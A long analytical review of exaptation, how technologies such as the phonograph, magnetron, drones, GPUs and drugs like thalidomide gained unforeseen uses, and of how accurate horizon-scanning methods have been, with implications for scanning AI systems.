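| Early sign | Takings from coin machines | Warmth near the tubes | Illness of laboratory staff | Scouting flights in 2014 | Scientific calculations on gaming cards |
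| Kind of surprise | Ranked too low | Wrong date | Missing from the list | Wrong source | Ranked too low |

The insecticide case is the only clear omission, and it lasted only until the first discovery. In the other four cases, someone had already written down or demonstrated something close to the later use. This fits the Defense Science Board's view that true surprise is rare, but the same objection about hindsight applies.

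One of the two kinds of early sign is a side effect of something designed for another job, which is what people noticed in the magnetron and insecticide cases. Iproniazid's effect on mood was also a side effect of this kind. In *Exploring the dynamics of novelty production through exaptation*, Andriani and Kaminska (2020) studied eight discoveries from more than a century of coal tar's history. About half of the radical new technologies started from an unexpected effect of the material.

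The phonograph, the drone and the graphics chip did what their makers had intended, but for different customers. They recorded sound, carried a small load by remote control and did arithmetic in parallel. Andriani and Kaminska describe a similar contrast with GPS, the satellite navigation system. Guiding a car depends on the same effect as guiding a bomb, whereas detecting volcanic ash depends on a different one, the way ash weakens the signal. This contrast suggests two questions for a scan: what else does the technology do, and who else might want what it already does? Asking the first might have revealed the oven and the nerve agents, and asking the second might have revealed the other three uses.

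A scan that looked two years ahead from the date of each invention might have caught the nerve agents in time, but none of the others. Those would have needed repeat scans. There were fresh signs that people were trying new uses for phonographs by 1889, graphics chips by 2005 and drones by 2014, so scans in those years would have had much more evidence to draw on than scans at the start.

### Why inventors misjudge the uses of their inventions

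The economic historian Rosenberg tried to explain such mistakes in his 1996 paper *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. His main example is the laser. Lawyers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, at first refused to patent it because light had never mattered to telephone communications. Thirty years later, lasers were used to repair retinas, cut cloth and play compact discs, but their greatest effect had been on the telephone. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first to send laser light through glass fibres, in 1988, could carry 40,000, and those of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

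Rosenberg doesn't think the lawyers were stupid, because a laser was of no use for telephone calls without optical fibres, which were not yet good enough in the early 1960s. To see the laser's importance, the lawyers would have had to foresee a second invention and combine the two. The graphics chip likewise depended on large collections of labelled photographs, which made it worthwhile to train a big network.

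Many inventions also work poorly at first. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, expected very little demand for computers in the late 1940s, when a computer filled a huge room and used 18,000 vacuum tubes. Rosenberg considers this a fair judgement of the machine as it was, but Watson failed to foresee how much it would improve. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences dismissed gas turbines for aircraft because it expected them to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year, the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The first microwave oven weighed 670 pounds, and anyone who judged the technology by that model would have made the same mistake.

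People also make errors because they tend to understand a new thing as a supplement to an old one. Bell titled his telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Marconi expected radio to carry private messages to places wires could not reach, such as ships, and did not think of broadcasting to the public. Edison's emphasis on dictation looks similar, since he presented the phonograph as a replacement for the stenographer.

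Rosenberg also notes that inventors often set out to solve a narrow problem. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines, and for a long time people saw it only as a pump. In his view, recognising what the public might want takes imagination more than technical knowledge. Marconi understood radio, but David Sarnoff, an immigrant without much education, saw that it could bring news and music into every home.

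This account suits the oven and the laser better than the weapons. Rosenberg wanted to explain economic importance, which usually requires years of improvement and a product people can afford. Harm can require much less. The German army recognised the value of Schrader's compound within months, and the drones the Islamic State group used over Mosul needed only modest changes. Forecasters can ask whether a technology could do serious damage in its present state without having to predict decades of progress, so Rosenberg's pessimism may be too strong for some dangerous uses.

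It may also be too general. In a comment published with Rosenberg's paper, the economist Luc Soete argued that some kinds of research are much more predictable than others. Drug research involves a good deal of trial and error, whereas chip designers have made components smaller fairly steadily. A forecaster in 2005 could therefore have made a decent estimate of how fast the graphics chips of 2012 would be, but would have found it harder to predict who would want them.

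### The missing failures

All five technologies are well known because the new use succeeded, so they are useless for estimating how often new uses appear. Suppose that a thousand technologies came onto the market in some period. A historian could write the same account of five successes whether five of the thousand gained a major new use or five hundred did.

Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal", though he adds that he chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. That makes his account relevant to the economy, but his examples may still be unrepresentative. Soete wondered whether historians take an interest in certain technologies because their effects were unexpected. If so, a collection of famous inventions will exaggerate how often inventors are wrong about a product's main use, because historians have less to write about when the inventor predicted it correctly.

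Failed predictions of new uses are missing too. In an 1878 article, Edison promised clocks that would announce lunch and send a young woman's suitor home at ten. In 1946 Spencer was enthusiastic about using microwaves to dry ink and cure tobacco. Osepchuk records that potential customers sent Raytheon about 250 enquiries in the late 1950s, about uses such as sterilising soil and warming frozen horse serum. In the 1960s companies on the American West Coast spent many millions of dollars on industrial microwave equipment, such as dryers for potato chips, and nearly all of the ventures failed. As late as 1966 one engineer suggested that microwaves might soon be used to mine gold and demolish old buildings. Someone who remembers only the oven will think the magnetron's new use was easier to identify in advance than it was.

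The same goes for early signs. The warning in The Phonogram looks foolish because music became the phonograph's main use, but advice to concentrate on the main business may well be right most of the time. In another comment on Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr says that 70% of new supermarket products disappear within a year. To learn whether unexpected revenue is a reliable sign of a lasting new use, one would have to count all the products that had it, including those that people soon forgot.

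Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction, most of all for harmful uses. We know about tabun partly because the Allies captured German stocks, factories and scientists. If a government turned a civilian discovery into a weapon, then abandoned the project and kept its files closed, the case would not appear in any collection of famous examples.

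## How often new uses appear, and who finds them

To measure how often technologies gain new uses, a researcher has to choose the technologies first and then find out how they were later used. Medicines suit this approach better than most products because regulators approve each drug for stated uses on a known date, doctors may then prescribe it for other conditions, and reference works record the uses that catch on. Andriani and colleagues used these records to make what they believe is the first measurement of exaptation in any industry.

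### The later uses of 83 drugs

Andriani and colleagues studied 83 new types of drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1998 to 2000, leaving out two because of safety concerns. The drugs came onto the market with 151 uses in total. By 2013 the reference work DrugDex listed another 430, about five per drug, not counting those it rated ineffective. The researchers report that 179 of these emergent uses, or 42%, were exaptive.

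The correct number is probably 182, the total in the paper's comparison of two ways of judging the uses. The yearly counts in its main table (82, 51 and 46) add up to 179, but the percentages and averages printed beside them match 94, 52 and 36, which add up to 182. Either total gives 42% after rounding, so the main result doesn't change. The discrepancy matters more for single years. For drugs approved in 2000, the exaptive share is 36% by one set of counts and 46% by the other.

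Most of the new uses appeared within five years. For the drugs approved in 1998, the researchers counted emergent uses in 2003 and again in 2013, and the total had grown by only 20%, so about five-sixths of the uses known after fifteen years were already known after five. The main uses of the phonograph and the microwave oven took much longer to appear, but a doctor who suspects that a drug will help with another disease can give the same pill to the next patient, whereas Raytheon had to design an oven. New uses that need no new equipment may generally appear sooner. That would suit a scan with a short horizon, but it would leave less time to act on a warning.

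### Deciding which uses are new in kind

Andriani and colleagues judged the distance between old and new uses in two ways. One relied on the American version of the World Health Organization's disease classification, which divides diseases into 17 general classes, then sub-classes, then individual conditions. A new use counted as exaptive unless both uses fell into the same sub-class. Tolcapone, for example, is approved for Parkinson's disease, which is classified as a disease of the nervous system. Some doctors prescribe it for depression, a mental disorder, so that use counts as exaptive. Where a use matched several diseases, the researchers took the shortest distance, which lowered the count of exaptive uses.

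The map is easy to apply, but it groups diseases by anatomy and cause, which don't always indicate what a drug does. A drug that relieves pain in cancer patients can be put in the class for tumours, even though it doesn't treat the cancer. So two people also read about each pair of uses, including how the drug acts on the body in each, and decided case by case. When they disagreed, they did more research until they agreed.

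The map and the readers' judgments gave the same classification for about four-fifths of the uses. By both methods, 162 uses were exaptive; 62 were exaptive by the map alone and 20 by the readers' judgments alone. The 42% figure comes from the readers, and the map would have given 52%. The choice of method therefore changes the result by ten percentage points, even in an industry with an official catalogue of its customers' needs.

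An exaptive use also had to be new to the public. The researchers searched a large database of medical papers for those that had linked a drug with its new use before the drug first went on sale. They found such papers for 26 uses, which they reclassified as non-exaptive. A similar check of patents made little difference.

Those 26 may be the most interesting uses in the study for a forecaster, because anyone could have found them by searching the literature on the day the drug was launched. They make up only about a tenth of the uses the map classed as distant. For the rest, the search found nothing in print, though the manufacturer or a few doctors may have had suspicions. The study gives a rough idea of how many distant uses a literature search would have caught, but not of how many false leads it would also have found, because the study doesn't count suggestions in old papers that never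 led to a use.

### Thalidomide and the uneven spread of new uses

Hardly any of the drugs were close to the average of 2.2 exaptive uses per drug. More than half (46 of 83) had no exaptive use, 13 had no new use of any kind, and one had 45.

The extreme case was thalidomide, which went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative. It left the market in the early 1960s because it caused severe malformations in unborn children. In 1964 the physician Jacob Sheskin wanted to sedate a dying patient who had a very painful complication of leprosy. He tried thalidomide for its original purpose and came across a new use when both the pain and the complication disappeared.

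Doctors later found that thalidomide helped with mouth ulcers and wasting in people with AIDS. It also helped with graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's body, and with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The drug acts through at least seven molecular pathways, and nobody had anticipated any of them. By one count, doctors have tried it on 130 disorders. Andriani and colleagues also repeat a claim that Sheskin's discovery led to the closure of 90% of the world's leprosy hospitals. This is hard to believe, because thalidomide treats a complication of leprosy and antibiotics cured the infection itself.

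If thalidomide is the drug with 45 exaptive uses, as its description as the most extreme case implies, it accounts for a quarter of all exaptive uses in the sample. Without it, the overall exaptive share of later uses falls from 42% to about 36%, assuming nearly all its later uses were exaptive. It also explains why 1998, the year the FDA approved it, looks so unusual. By the figures that add up to 182, exaptive uses made up 53% of the later uses of drugs approved in 1998, against 34% for 1999 and 36% for 2000. Without thalidomide, the 1998 share drops to about 37%.

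Thalidomide leads partly because it is older. If another country had approved a drug before the FDA did, the researchers counted from the earlier approval. That gave people 57 years to find new uses for thalidomide, compared with about 15 for most of the other drugs.

The counts of exaptive uses per drug are consistent with a power law, a pattern in which a few cases are far larger than the rest and an even larger one may always turn up. If so, a bigger sample might not give a steadier average. Only 37 drugs had any exaptive use, which is too few to be sure of the pattern. Even so, predicting no exaptive use for the next drug, with a small chance of dozens, is a better forecast than predicting two.

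Drugs with more later uses overall also tended to have more exaptive ones, with a rank correlation of 0.66 (where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly). This is partly because the total includes the exaptive uses. Still, the correlation gives some reason to look again at a product that has already gained several new uses, even if they are all close to the original one.

### The uses that mattered most

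Few of the new uses changed medicine much. Andriani and colleagues called a use radical if it brought a new or greatly improved treatment for a disease that doctors could not treat or treated poorly. About 10% of exaptive uses were radical, compared with just under 5% of all emergent uses. Those percentages imply about 20 radical uses, of which 19 (95%) were exaptive. Seven of the 19 were uses of thalidomide.

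The 95% figure is less surprising than it looks because companies are often already working on the diseases closest to a drug's original target. A new use there is more likely to compete with an existing treatment, while untreated diseases will tend to be further away. Even so, only about one in ten exaptive uses was radical.

Still, if harmful uses follow the same pattern, a scan that considered only uses closely related to the intended one would miss most of the serious ones. The drug data cannot show whether they do, because "radical" here refers to benefits for patients. A dangerous use may not need to be very novel, as with the Islamic State group's drones.

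### Users as discoverers

Andriani and colleagues support their results with an earlier survey of who found new uses for the 29 drugs approved in 1998. The survey identified 143 new uses that appeared within about five years, traced the first published report of each, and asked each report's authors whether the idea had been theirs. Practising clinicians had discovered 82 of the uses, or 57%, without the involvement of researchers at drug companies or universities. Such researchers had made, or helped to make, the other 61 discoveries.

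Clinicians probably found more new uses than the survey could count. Von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong write in *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations* that doctors who discover a valuable new use apply it to their own patients but often have little incentive to tell others about it. A use that nobody writes up will not reach a database. The total of 143 is therefore likely too low, and the clinicians' share may be too, because university researchers publish as a normal part of their job.

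Doctors can widely adopt a new use for a drug without waiting for a regulator to examine it. Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006) reports that 21% of prescriptions in a broad US sample from 2001 were for conditions the drug was not approved to treat. This figure counts prescriptions rather than distinct uses, so a single popular use may outweigh hundreds of rare ones, and many of the uses were probably close to the approved one.

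Users also seem more likely than manufacturers to find new uses for a product. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, a study of modified IKEA products, cites earlier work by Riggs and von Hippel on 64 modifications to scientific instruments. Half of the users' modifications gave the instrument a new functional capability, compared with fewer than 10% of the manufacturers'. An instrument can gain a capability and still serve its old purpose, as when a microscope is fitted with a way to measure what it magnifies, so half is probably an overestimate of the rate of exaptation. That is a weaker explanation for the gap between users and manufacturers. A developer who asks only its own engineers how people might use a product leaves out the group with the better record of finding new uses.

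### Starting from a product or from a problem

*The Emergence of Novel Product Uses* also examines how people arrive at a new use, drawing on 3,029 modifications that IKEA customers described on IKEAHackers.net between 2006 and 2019. Some customers adapted a product, such as one who shortened and decorated a stool for children. Others turned the same model of stool into a swing, a clothes rack or a small bicycle. At least three online workers compared each original product with the modified one and voted on whether the intended use had changed. In half of the modifications, most of the workers voted that it had.

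Many customers also explained why they had started. The researchers classified a post as product-first if the customer had, say, a stool and wondered what it could become, and as problem-first if the customer needed, say, a swing and looked for something to make it from. After adjusting for the products' price, weight and popularity, they found that a modification had a 55% chance of being exaptive if it began with a problem and a 42% chance if it began with a product.

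The study explains part of the difference by functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people had to fix a candle to a door using tacks and a few other items. The solution was to tack a small box to the door as a shelf. People were less likely to think of this when the box was full of tacks, because they saw it as a container. Later experiments found that showing designers an example led them to copy its features, even unsuitable ones. Similarly, someone who starts with an IKEA stool has already seen a person sitting on it in a showroom.

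The study also accepts another explanation. People with a problem usually buy a product made to solve it if they can. Those who improvise, for example by sawing a stool apart, have often found nothing suitable in the shops, so their solutions tend to involve products made for something else. This could produce the gap between 55% and 42% even without functional fixedness.

The effect of experience is some evidence that fixedness matters too. Among people posting their first modification, product-first searches were 14 percentage points less likely than problem-first searches to produce an exaptive result. Among people who had posted once before, the gap was only two points, which could easily be chance. With more experience the gap may have reversed, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell. Practice in repurposing products seems to make people less fixed on a product's usual use. But the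 averages in the study imply that fewer than a tenth of the posts came from people who had posted before, so this result depends on a small group who may have been unusually inventive from the start.

The gap was also smaller for modular products, which can be taken apart and put together in other ways. The researchers measured modularity by the number of categories in which IKEA sold the same product. The gap was 15 points for products in a single category and six points for those in five or more. Modularity seems to work differently from experience, because it mainly increased the number of exaptive modifications that their makers described with words such as "stumble" or "surprise". This suggests that taking things apart leads people to uses they were not looking for. Only about one in seven descriptions of exaptive modifications included such words, but people may well leave out the accidents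 when they describe a success.

Too much modularity can make new uses less likely. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016), in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants*, expected inventions of intermediate complexity to have the most potential for exaptation. When parts depend heavily on one another, changing one disrupts the rest. Parts are usually fully independent only because designers have imposed strict rules on how they fit together, and those rules exclude some arrangements. According to *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing's patent data supported this expectation, but furniture is too simple to reach the point at which more modularity becomes a drawback.

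A horizon scan of a single technology is a product-first search, and the people who know the technology best have usually spent years seeing it in its intended role. The IKEA results suggest starting with what various people want and cannot easily get, then asking whether the technology would supply it. Product-first search still seems worth keeping, since it produced over a third of the exaptive modifications, and online raters found those just as novel as the ones that began with a problem.

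The comparison with scanning is limited because an IKEA customer with a problem could choose from thousands of products, while someone scanning an AI system has only that system to work with. The customers also knew their own needs, whereas a panel has to guess at strangers' needs. According to the study, its result probably applies specifically to users. Inventors and manufacturers know less about other people's problems, and Andriani and Kaminska's history of coal tar suggests that many of their exaptations began with the product.

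### Borrowing between fields

Patents offer far larger samples than drugs or furniture. He, Lee and Lee (2024), in *Innovation beyond intention*, examined 3.4 million US patents from 1980 to 2010 by comparing each with the earlier patents it cited. Their idea was that exaptation takes much the same technology into a different field. They therefore multiplied two numbers, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{exaptation value} = \text{content similarity} \times \text{field distance}$$

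The researchers measured content similarity by using a language model to turn each patent's summary into a list of 384 numbers, then calculating how closely the lists matched. They based field distance on the codes that patent offices use to classify inventions. If one patent has codes A and B and another has B and C, the patents share one of three codes, so the overlap is 0.33 and the distance is 0.67. The researchers averaged the overlap across four levels of classification, from broad sections to narrow groups, then subtracted that average from one.

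These are three of their results:

| Later patent | Earlier patent it cites | Content similarity | Field distance | Exaptation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting DNA into cells, 1983 | The only usable earlier patent | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Herbicide-resistant soybean, 2005 | DuPont patent of 1992 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Herbicide-resistant soybean, 2005 | Patent of 1994 | Above 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

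The similarity scores in the first two rows are nearly the same, so almost all the difference in value comes from the distance between fields. In the last row the content is almost identical, but the value is zero because the technology stayed in the same field.

Over the three decades, the average patent's highest exaptation value rose by between 28% and 39%, depending on the area of technology. He and colleagues take this as a sign that inventors increasingly draw on other fields. Yet the share of patents whose lowest value was above a fixed threshold fell. Both trends could appear simply because patents cited more earlier patents over time, since a longer list is more likely to include a very high value and a very low one. In their data, patents that cited more earlier ones did have higher maximum values and lower minimum values.

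Even a perfect measure of borrowing would not measure unintended use, because an inventor who takes a method from another field may be using it exactly as its creator hoped. Someone who patents a new glue presumably expects it to hold together many kinds of thing, but a shoemaker's patent that cites the glue would still score highly. The measure can also miss new uses, since a drug can gain a completely new use without anybody filing a patent. He and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that they deliberately left serendipity out of their definition.

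Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing tried to measure unintended use more closely. They examined about 19,000 US patents granted in the first half of 1991 and the later patents that cited them before the end of 1999. A citation counted only if the later patent's main class differed from every class the patent office had given the earlier one, including secondary classes for other applications. Each patent's score was the share of its citations that counted. A 1938 magnetron patent illustrates the test, because its classes covered electric lamps and discharge devices, while Spencer's 1950 patent for microwave cooking was in the class for food.

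The magnetron also shows where the test goes wrong. The idea of cooking with radio waves was older than the 1938 patent, but no patent examiner had filed the magnetron under food. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing acknowledge that a citation from another class does not prove that an invention gained a new function, and they call their measure "exaptive potential".

It can also be hard to tell whether a scientific paper has gained a new function. Ferreira, Reisz and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution*, grouped more than 450,000 physics articles into fields and looked for well-known papers whose citations had moved from one field to another. One example is a 1947 paper by Philip Wallace on the electrical properties of graphite. To simplify the calculation, Wallace began with a single layer of carbon atoms. Such layers, now called graphene, later became a research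 subject themselves, and the people studying them took up his paper, which he had not foreseen. But they used his calculation for what it had always described, the behaviour of electrons in one layer of carbon, so it is debatable whether its function changed.

### What the rates have in common

Patent scores do not give a rate of new uses. The other studies do, and their figures look alike:

| What the researchers counted | What made a case new in kind | Share |
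|---|---|---|
| 430 later uses of 83 drugs | Two readers judged the uses to be distinct | 42% |
| 3,029 modified IKEA products | Most online raters said the intended use had changed | 50% |
| Users' modifications of scientific instruments | The instrument gained a new functional capability | 50% |
| Manufacturers' modifications of scientific instruments | The instrument gained a new functional capability | Under 10% |

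The first three figures may be similar by coincidence. Each depends on how the judges distinguished a new function from an extension of the old one, and using a disease map instead of readers to make that distinction raised the drug figure to 52%.

All four figures are also shares of new uses or modifications that somebody had already made, so they do not give the chance that a particular product will gain an exaptive use. It is easy to confuse the two. Ferreira and colleagues, for instance, cite the drug study as estimating that about 40% of drugs "started as something else", but the study's figure is a share of later uses, not of drugs. The chance for a single drug happens to be similar, because 37 of the 83 drugs, or 45%, had at least one exaptive use. Nobody could work out such a figure for IKEA products from the website, because it omits the millions of stools that people use only as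 seats.

### Why the rates do not carry over to AI or to harm

Andriani and colleagues call any extension of their results to other industries speculative. They expect the numbers to differ but the general pattern to hold, with a substantial share of uses being exaptive and users finding most of those. The general pattern, but not the 42% figure, is a reasonable starting point for specialised AI systems.

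A drug is the same molecule in 2013 as in 1998, but developers update AI systems and users can retrain some of them, so it is hard to say when a new use belongs to the old system. A drug also travels through the whole body and may act on many organs, which gave doctors many chances to notice unexpected effects of thalidomide. A program that labels X-rays produces only those labels, while one that designs molecules has a wider range of possible effects because people can make and use the molecules. A single rate of new uses for all specialised AI would therefore probably mean very little. Nobody keeps a register of AI uses comparable to DrugDex, or an official list of intended uses to compare it with.

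Harmful uses are hard to count for a more basic reason, which is that records of new uses tend to leave them out. DrugDex lists treatments, so it has no entry for poisoning, and it doesn't list thalidomide's effect on unborn children as a use, though that effect is why most people have heard of the drug. People post on IKEAHackers.net because they are proud of what they have made. Patents and scientific papers are public, so someone planning an attack has good reason not to write one.

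The absence of harmful uses in these studies is therefore not reassuring. When an event never occurs in a set of independent cases, statisticians often put the upper limit for its rate at three divided by the number of cases. For 182 exaptive drug uses, that would be about 1.6%. But the rule holds only if the records would have included harmful uses, and DrugDex would have left out poisonings however many there were.

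## How horizon scans work and how accurate they have been

Nobody can work out a rate of harmful new uses from existing records, so anyone who wants early warning has to ask people to look ahead. Health services, armies and conservation scientists have run horizon scans for years, using broadly similar procedures. Few have checked how accurate their scans were, and those that have usually checked only the items on their own lists.

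### The steps of a scan

According to Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, organisers usually start by deciding what question to answer, how wide a field to cover, how far ahead to look, who should take part and who will use the results. A trial search can show whether this scope works. The US Forest Service began by looking for emerging issues in "natural resources and the environment", found the topic too broad and narrowed it to forests.

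Participants then gather signals, which are early evidence that something may be changing, such as the first scientific paper on a new technique. They read papers, reports and news, attend conferences and ask people they know. Next they tag each signal by topic and credibility and group related ones, which produces a long list of possible issues. A panel scores the issues and usually keeps 10% to 30%. The length of the final list depends partly on who will read it, since a busy official may have time for only 15 or 20 half-page summaries.

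The last step is follow-up, when somebody decides which issues to act on and which to keep watching. Wintle and colleagues would keep this step separate from scoring. A panel can judge whether an issue is new and likely to develop, but how much the issue matters depends on values, so Wintle and colleagues leave that judgement to the organisations that will have to act. They also allow for "wild cards", issues that have little evidence behind them but whose possible consequences are severe enough to deserve immediate attention.

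A scan that relies on people will reflect their biases. Wintle and colleagues therefore recommend a panel whose members think differently from one another, and warn that scans run by researchers tend to include too many academics. This could matter a good deal for predicting new uses, because in the drug survey that Andriani and colleagues cite, practising clinicians found most of the new uses.

### The Delphi method

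Panels often score issues by some version of the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements separately and anonymously, learn what the others thought and then judge again. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or confident member to sway the rest. The annual conservation scan, which began in 2009, works like this:

1. About 25 experts search separately over several months, and each submits two to five issues without a name attached.
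2. A facilitator circulates summaries, and everyone scores each issue for a combination of novelty, plausibility and possible effect on conservation.
3. The facilitator draws up a shortlist of perhaps 30 issues, twice the number wanted.
4. Each expert investigates about five shortlisted issues that other people submitted, usually outside the expert's own field.
5. The group meets, discusses every shortlisted issue without knowing who proposed it, and scores them all again.
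6. The 15 issues with the highest scores go into an article in a scientific journal.

Twenty-five people each submit two to five issues, for a total of 50 to 125, and the panel discards 35 to 110 of them.

The fourth step uses outsiders because they should have fewer preconceptions, and the specialists can still add what they know when the group meets. Specialists may also be too hopeful. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of German and Austrian Delphi studies in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who claimed to know somewhat less.

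According to Wintle and colleagues, the Delphi method produces better forecasts and group judgements than ordinary meetings. But participants still drift towards important issues that everybody already knows, even when the organisers have asked for new ones. A firm chair helps, and the organisers can also ask participants whether they had heard of each issue and remove the familiar ones.

Averaging the scores causes a different problem, which is harder to correct, because it can hide a high score from the one member with relevant expertise. Suppose nine chest physicians and one psychiatrist had scored iproniazid's effect on mood out of ten in 1952. If the psychiatrist had given it nine and each physician had given it two, the average would have been 2.7, and the issue would probably have dropped off the list. Wintle and colleagues suggest checking agreement with Kendall's W, a statistic that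 runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, but one member's dissent over one issue would hardly affect it. Looking at the highest individual score for each issue would be a better way to find such a dissent.

### Open searches, watch lists and software

In exploratory scanning, analysts look for the first signs of anything new, while in issue-centred scanning they look for further evidence about issues already on a list. Exploratory scans suit uses missing from the list, and issue-centred scans suit uses whose date or source is uncertain. For drones, an exploratory scan could have added armed hobby aircraft to the list at any time after the FBI's 2011 arrest. An issue-centred scan might then have picked up the Islamic State group's scouting flights in 2014.

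Software can do much of the gathering. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System, which has informed Australian policy since 2006, collects news, research and social media posts that contain words such as "outbreak" or "dead". Registered users promote reports that look important and demote irrelevant ones. The system once picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm, which had bought used equipment from an affected farm in France. Further intelligence showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. Officials already knew about the virus, but the scan alerted them to a new way it could spread.

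Software is fast and can search far more text than any panel, but it cannot find what nobody has put online, and a keyword search requires some idea of what to look for. In 1952, a search for new antidepressants would have missed the reports from Sea View because hardly anyone used the word "antidepressant" yet. Language models reduce this problem by matching texts by meaning, as He and colleagues did with patents, but they help less with a use that nobody has written about.

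### Scoring the UK's health scan

The National Horizon Scanning Centre was the UK's main early warning system for new health technologies. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) tested its predictions in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, which they describe as the first quantitative evaluation of such a system. They treated each prediction like a medical test result and checked it against experts' opinions of the technology's impact three to five years later.

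The published percentages fit roughly these counts:

| | Proved important | Proved unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the centre | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 7 | 111 | 118 |

Three measures of accuracy come from such a table:

- Sensitivity is the share of developments that proved important which the scan had flagged. Here it was 5 out of 7, or 71%.
- Specificity is the share of developments that proved unimportant which the scan had left unflagged. Here it was 81 out of 111, or 73%.
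- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged developments that proved important. Here it was 5 out of 35, or 14%.

The estimate of sensitivity is very rough because there were so few important technologies. Its 95% confidence interval, approximately the range of true values that would fit the data, is 36% to 92%. The interval is 64% to 80% for specificity and 6% to 30% for positive predictive value.

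A positive predictive value of 14% means about six false alarms for every correct warning. The flags were still informative, because only about 6% of all the technologies proved important. A flagged technology was more than twice as likely to matter as one picked at random, and about six times as likely as one the centre had passed over. Simpson and colleagues also report that 98% of the unflagged technologies proved unimportant, but someone who dismissed every technology would have been right about 94% of the time.

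Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event of interest occurs:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

With the UK centre's sensitivity and specificity, 40% of flagged technologies would prove important if a fifth of all technologies did, but only about 3% would if one in a hundred did. Dangerous uses are presumably rarer than important medical technologies, so an equally accurate panel looking for them would raise many more false alarms for each correct warning.

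Some apparent false alarms may be warnings that worked. Simpson and colleagues point out that early warning systems exist mainly to help control how a technology spreads, so a warning may reduce the impact it predicted. This is a bigger problem for scans of dangerous uses, because if a warning leads somebody to prevent the harm, the prediction will look wrong to anyone who scores the scan later.

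The two misses were probably technologies that the centre had looked at and judged unimportant. The study probably left out technologies that nobody at the centre had noticed, because the experts gave their opinions three to five years after each prediction, and an unnoticed technology would have had no prediction. If seven of these had proved important, for example, the centre's true sensitivity would be 5 out of 14, or 36%.

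Doos and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tested how well oncologists could judge the likely impact of emerging cancer drugs over five years. The oncologists were good at recognising drugs that would not matter much, but they missed 37% of those that turned out to need official guidance. This sensitivity of 63% is close to the UK centre's, and it again appears to concern drugs already presented to the forecasters.

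In a third study that Doos and colleagues cite, 15 of 20 predictions about four medical technologies were accurate. The researchers attributed the errors to poor information about when the technologies would become available and to unexpected decisions about licensing and payment. All four technologies were already known, so the study did not test whether forecasters could discover new ones.

### A conservation scan ten years later

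The first annual conservation scan, in 2009, picked 15 little-known topics that might have large effects on wildlife and habitats. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on each topic, counted its mentions in scientific journals and the news, and used a Delphi-style process to score how its importance had changed. Five topics had had widespread effects, six moderate effects and one a small effect. The other three had not emerged.

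Five of the 15 topics (33%) were therefore correct by a strict standard, rising to 73% if moderate effects also count. Both figures are positive predictive values. It is hard to tell how much skill the panel showed, because people were judging their own scan and there is no comparison with topics chosen another way.

There is better evidence that the panel spotted issues early. Wintle and colleagues describe a 2010 survey of 12 conservation organisations in which 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastic pollution as an issue, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat, and 31% had not heard of using mobile phones to collect environmental data. All three topics were on the panel's 2009 list and were among the five with widespread effects.

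The phones are the most relevant of the three because they were an existing consumer product put to a new use. Wintle and colleagues describe that use as cutting-edge in 2009, which suggests that some people were already trying it. The panel had to recognise the new use and rank it highly, but probably did not have to invent it.

Sutherland and colleagues followed up only the 15 topics that the panel selected. If they had also checked the rejected submissions, they could have estimated how many important topics the panel passed over. That estimate would still have left out topics nobody submitted. Wintle and colleagues say that researchers need to examine issues that scans missed altogether.

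### Forecasts scored after the event

Long-range technology forecasts are easier to score than most scans because they usually include a date. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts rated each item on a five-point scale from "bingo" to "what were they thinking?". About 45% of the items passed, meaning that their average rating was at least "okay".

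Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers other readings but thinks they most likely expected that share to come true, which would make them very overconfident. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the highest-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the lowest.

Two of the four best-rated items mention lasers. One predicted many uses for them, including communication, and the other predicted cheap worldwide communication "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Lasers in telephone cables were Rosenberg's main example of a use that the inventors' own lawyers failed to foresee in the early 1960s. This use was on a published list by 1967, about two decades before the first transatlantic cable of this kind, but the same list also included poor predictions such as human hibernation.

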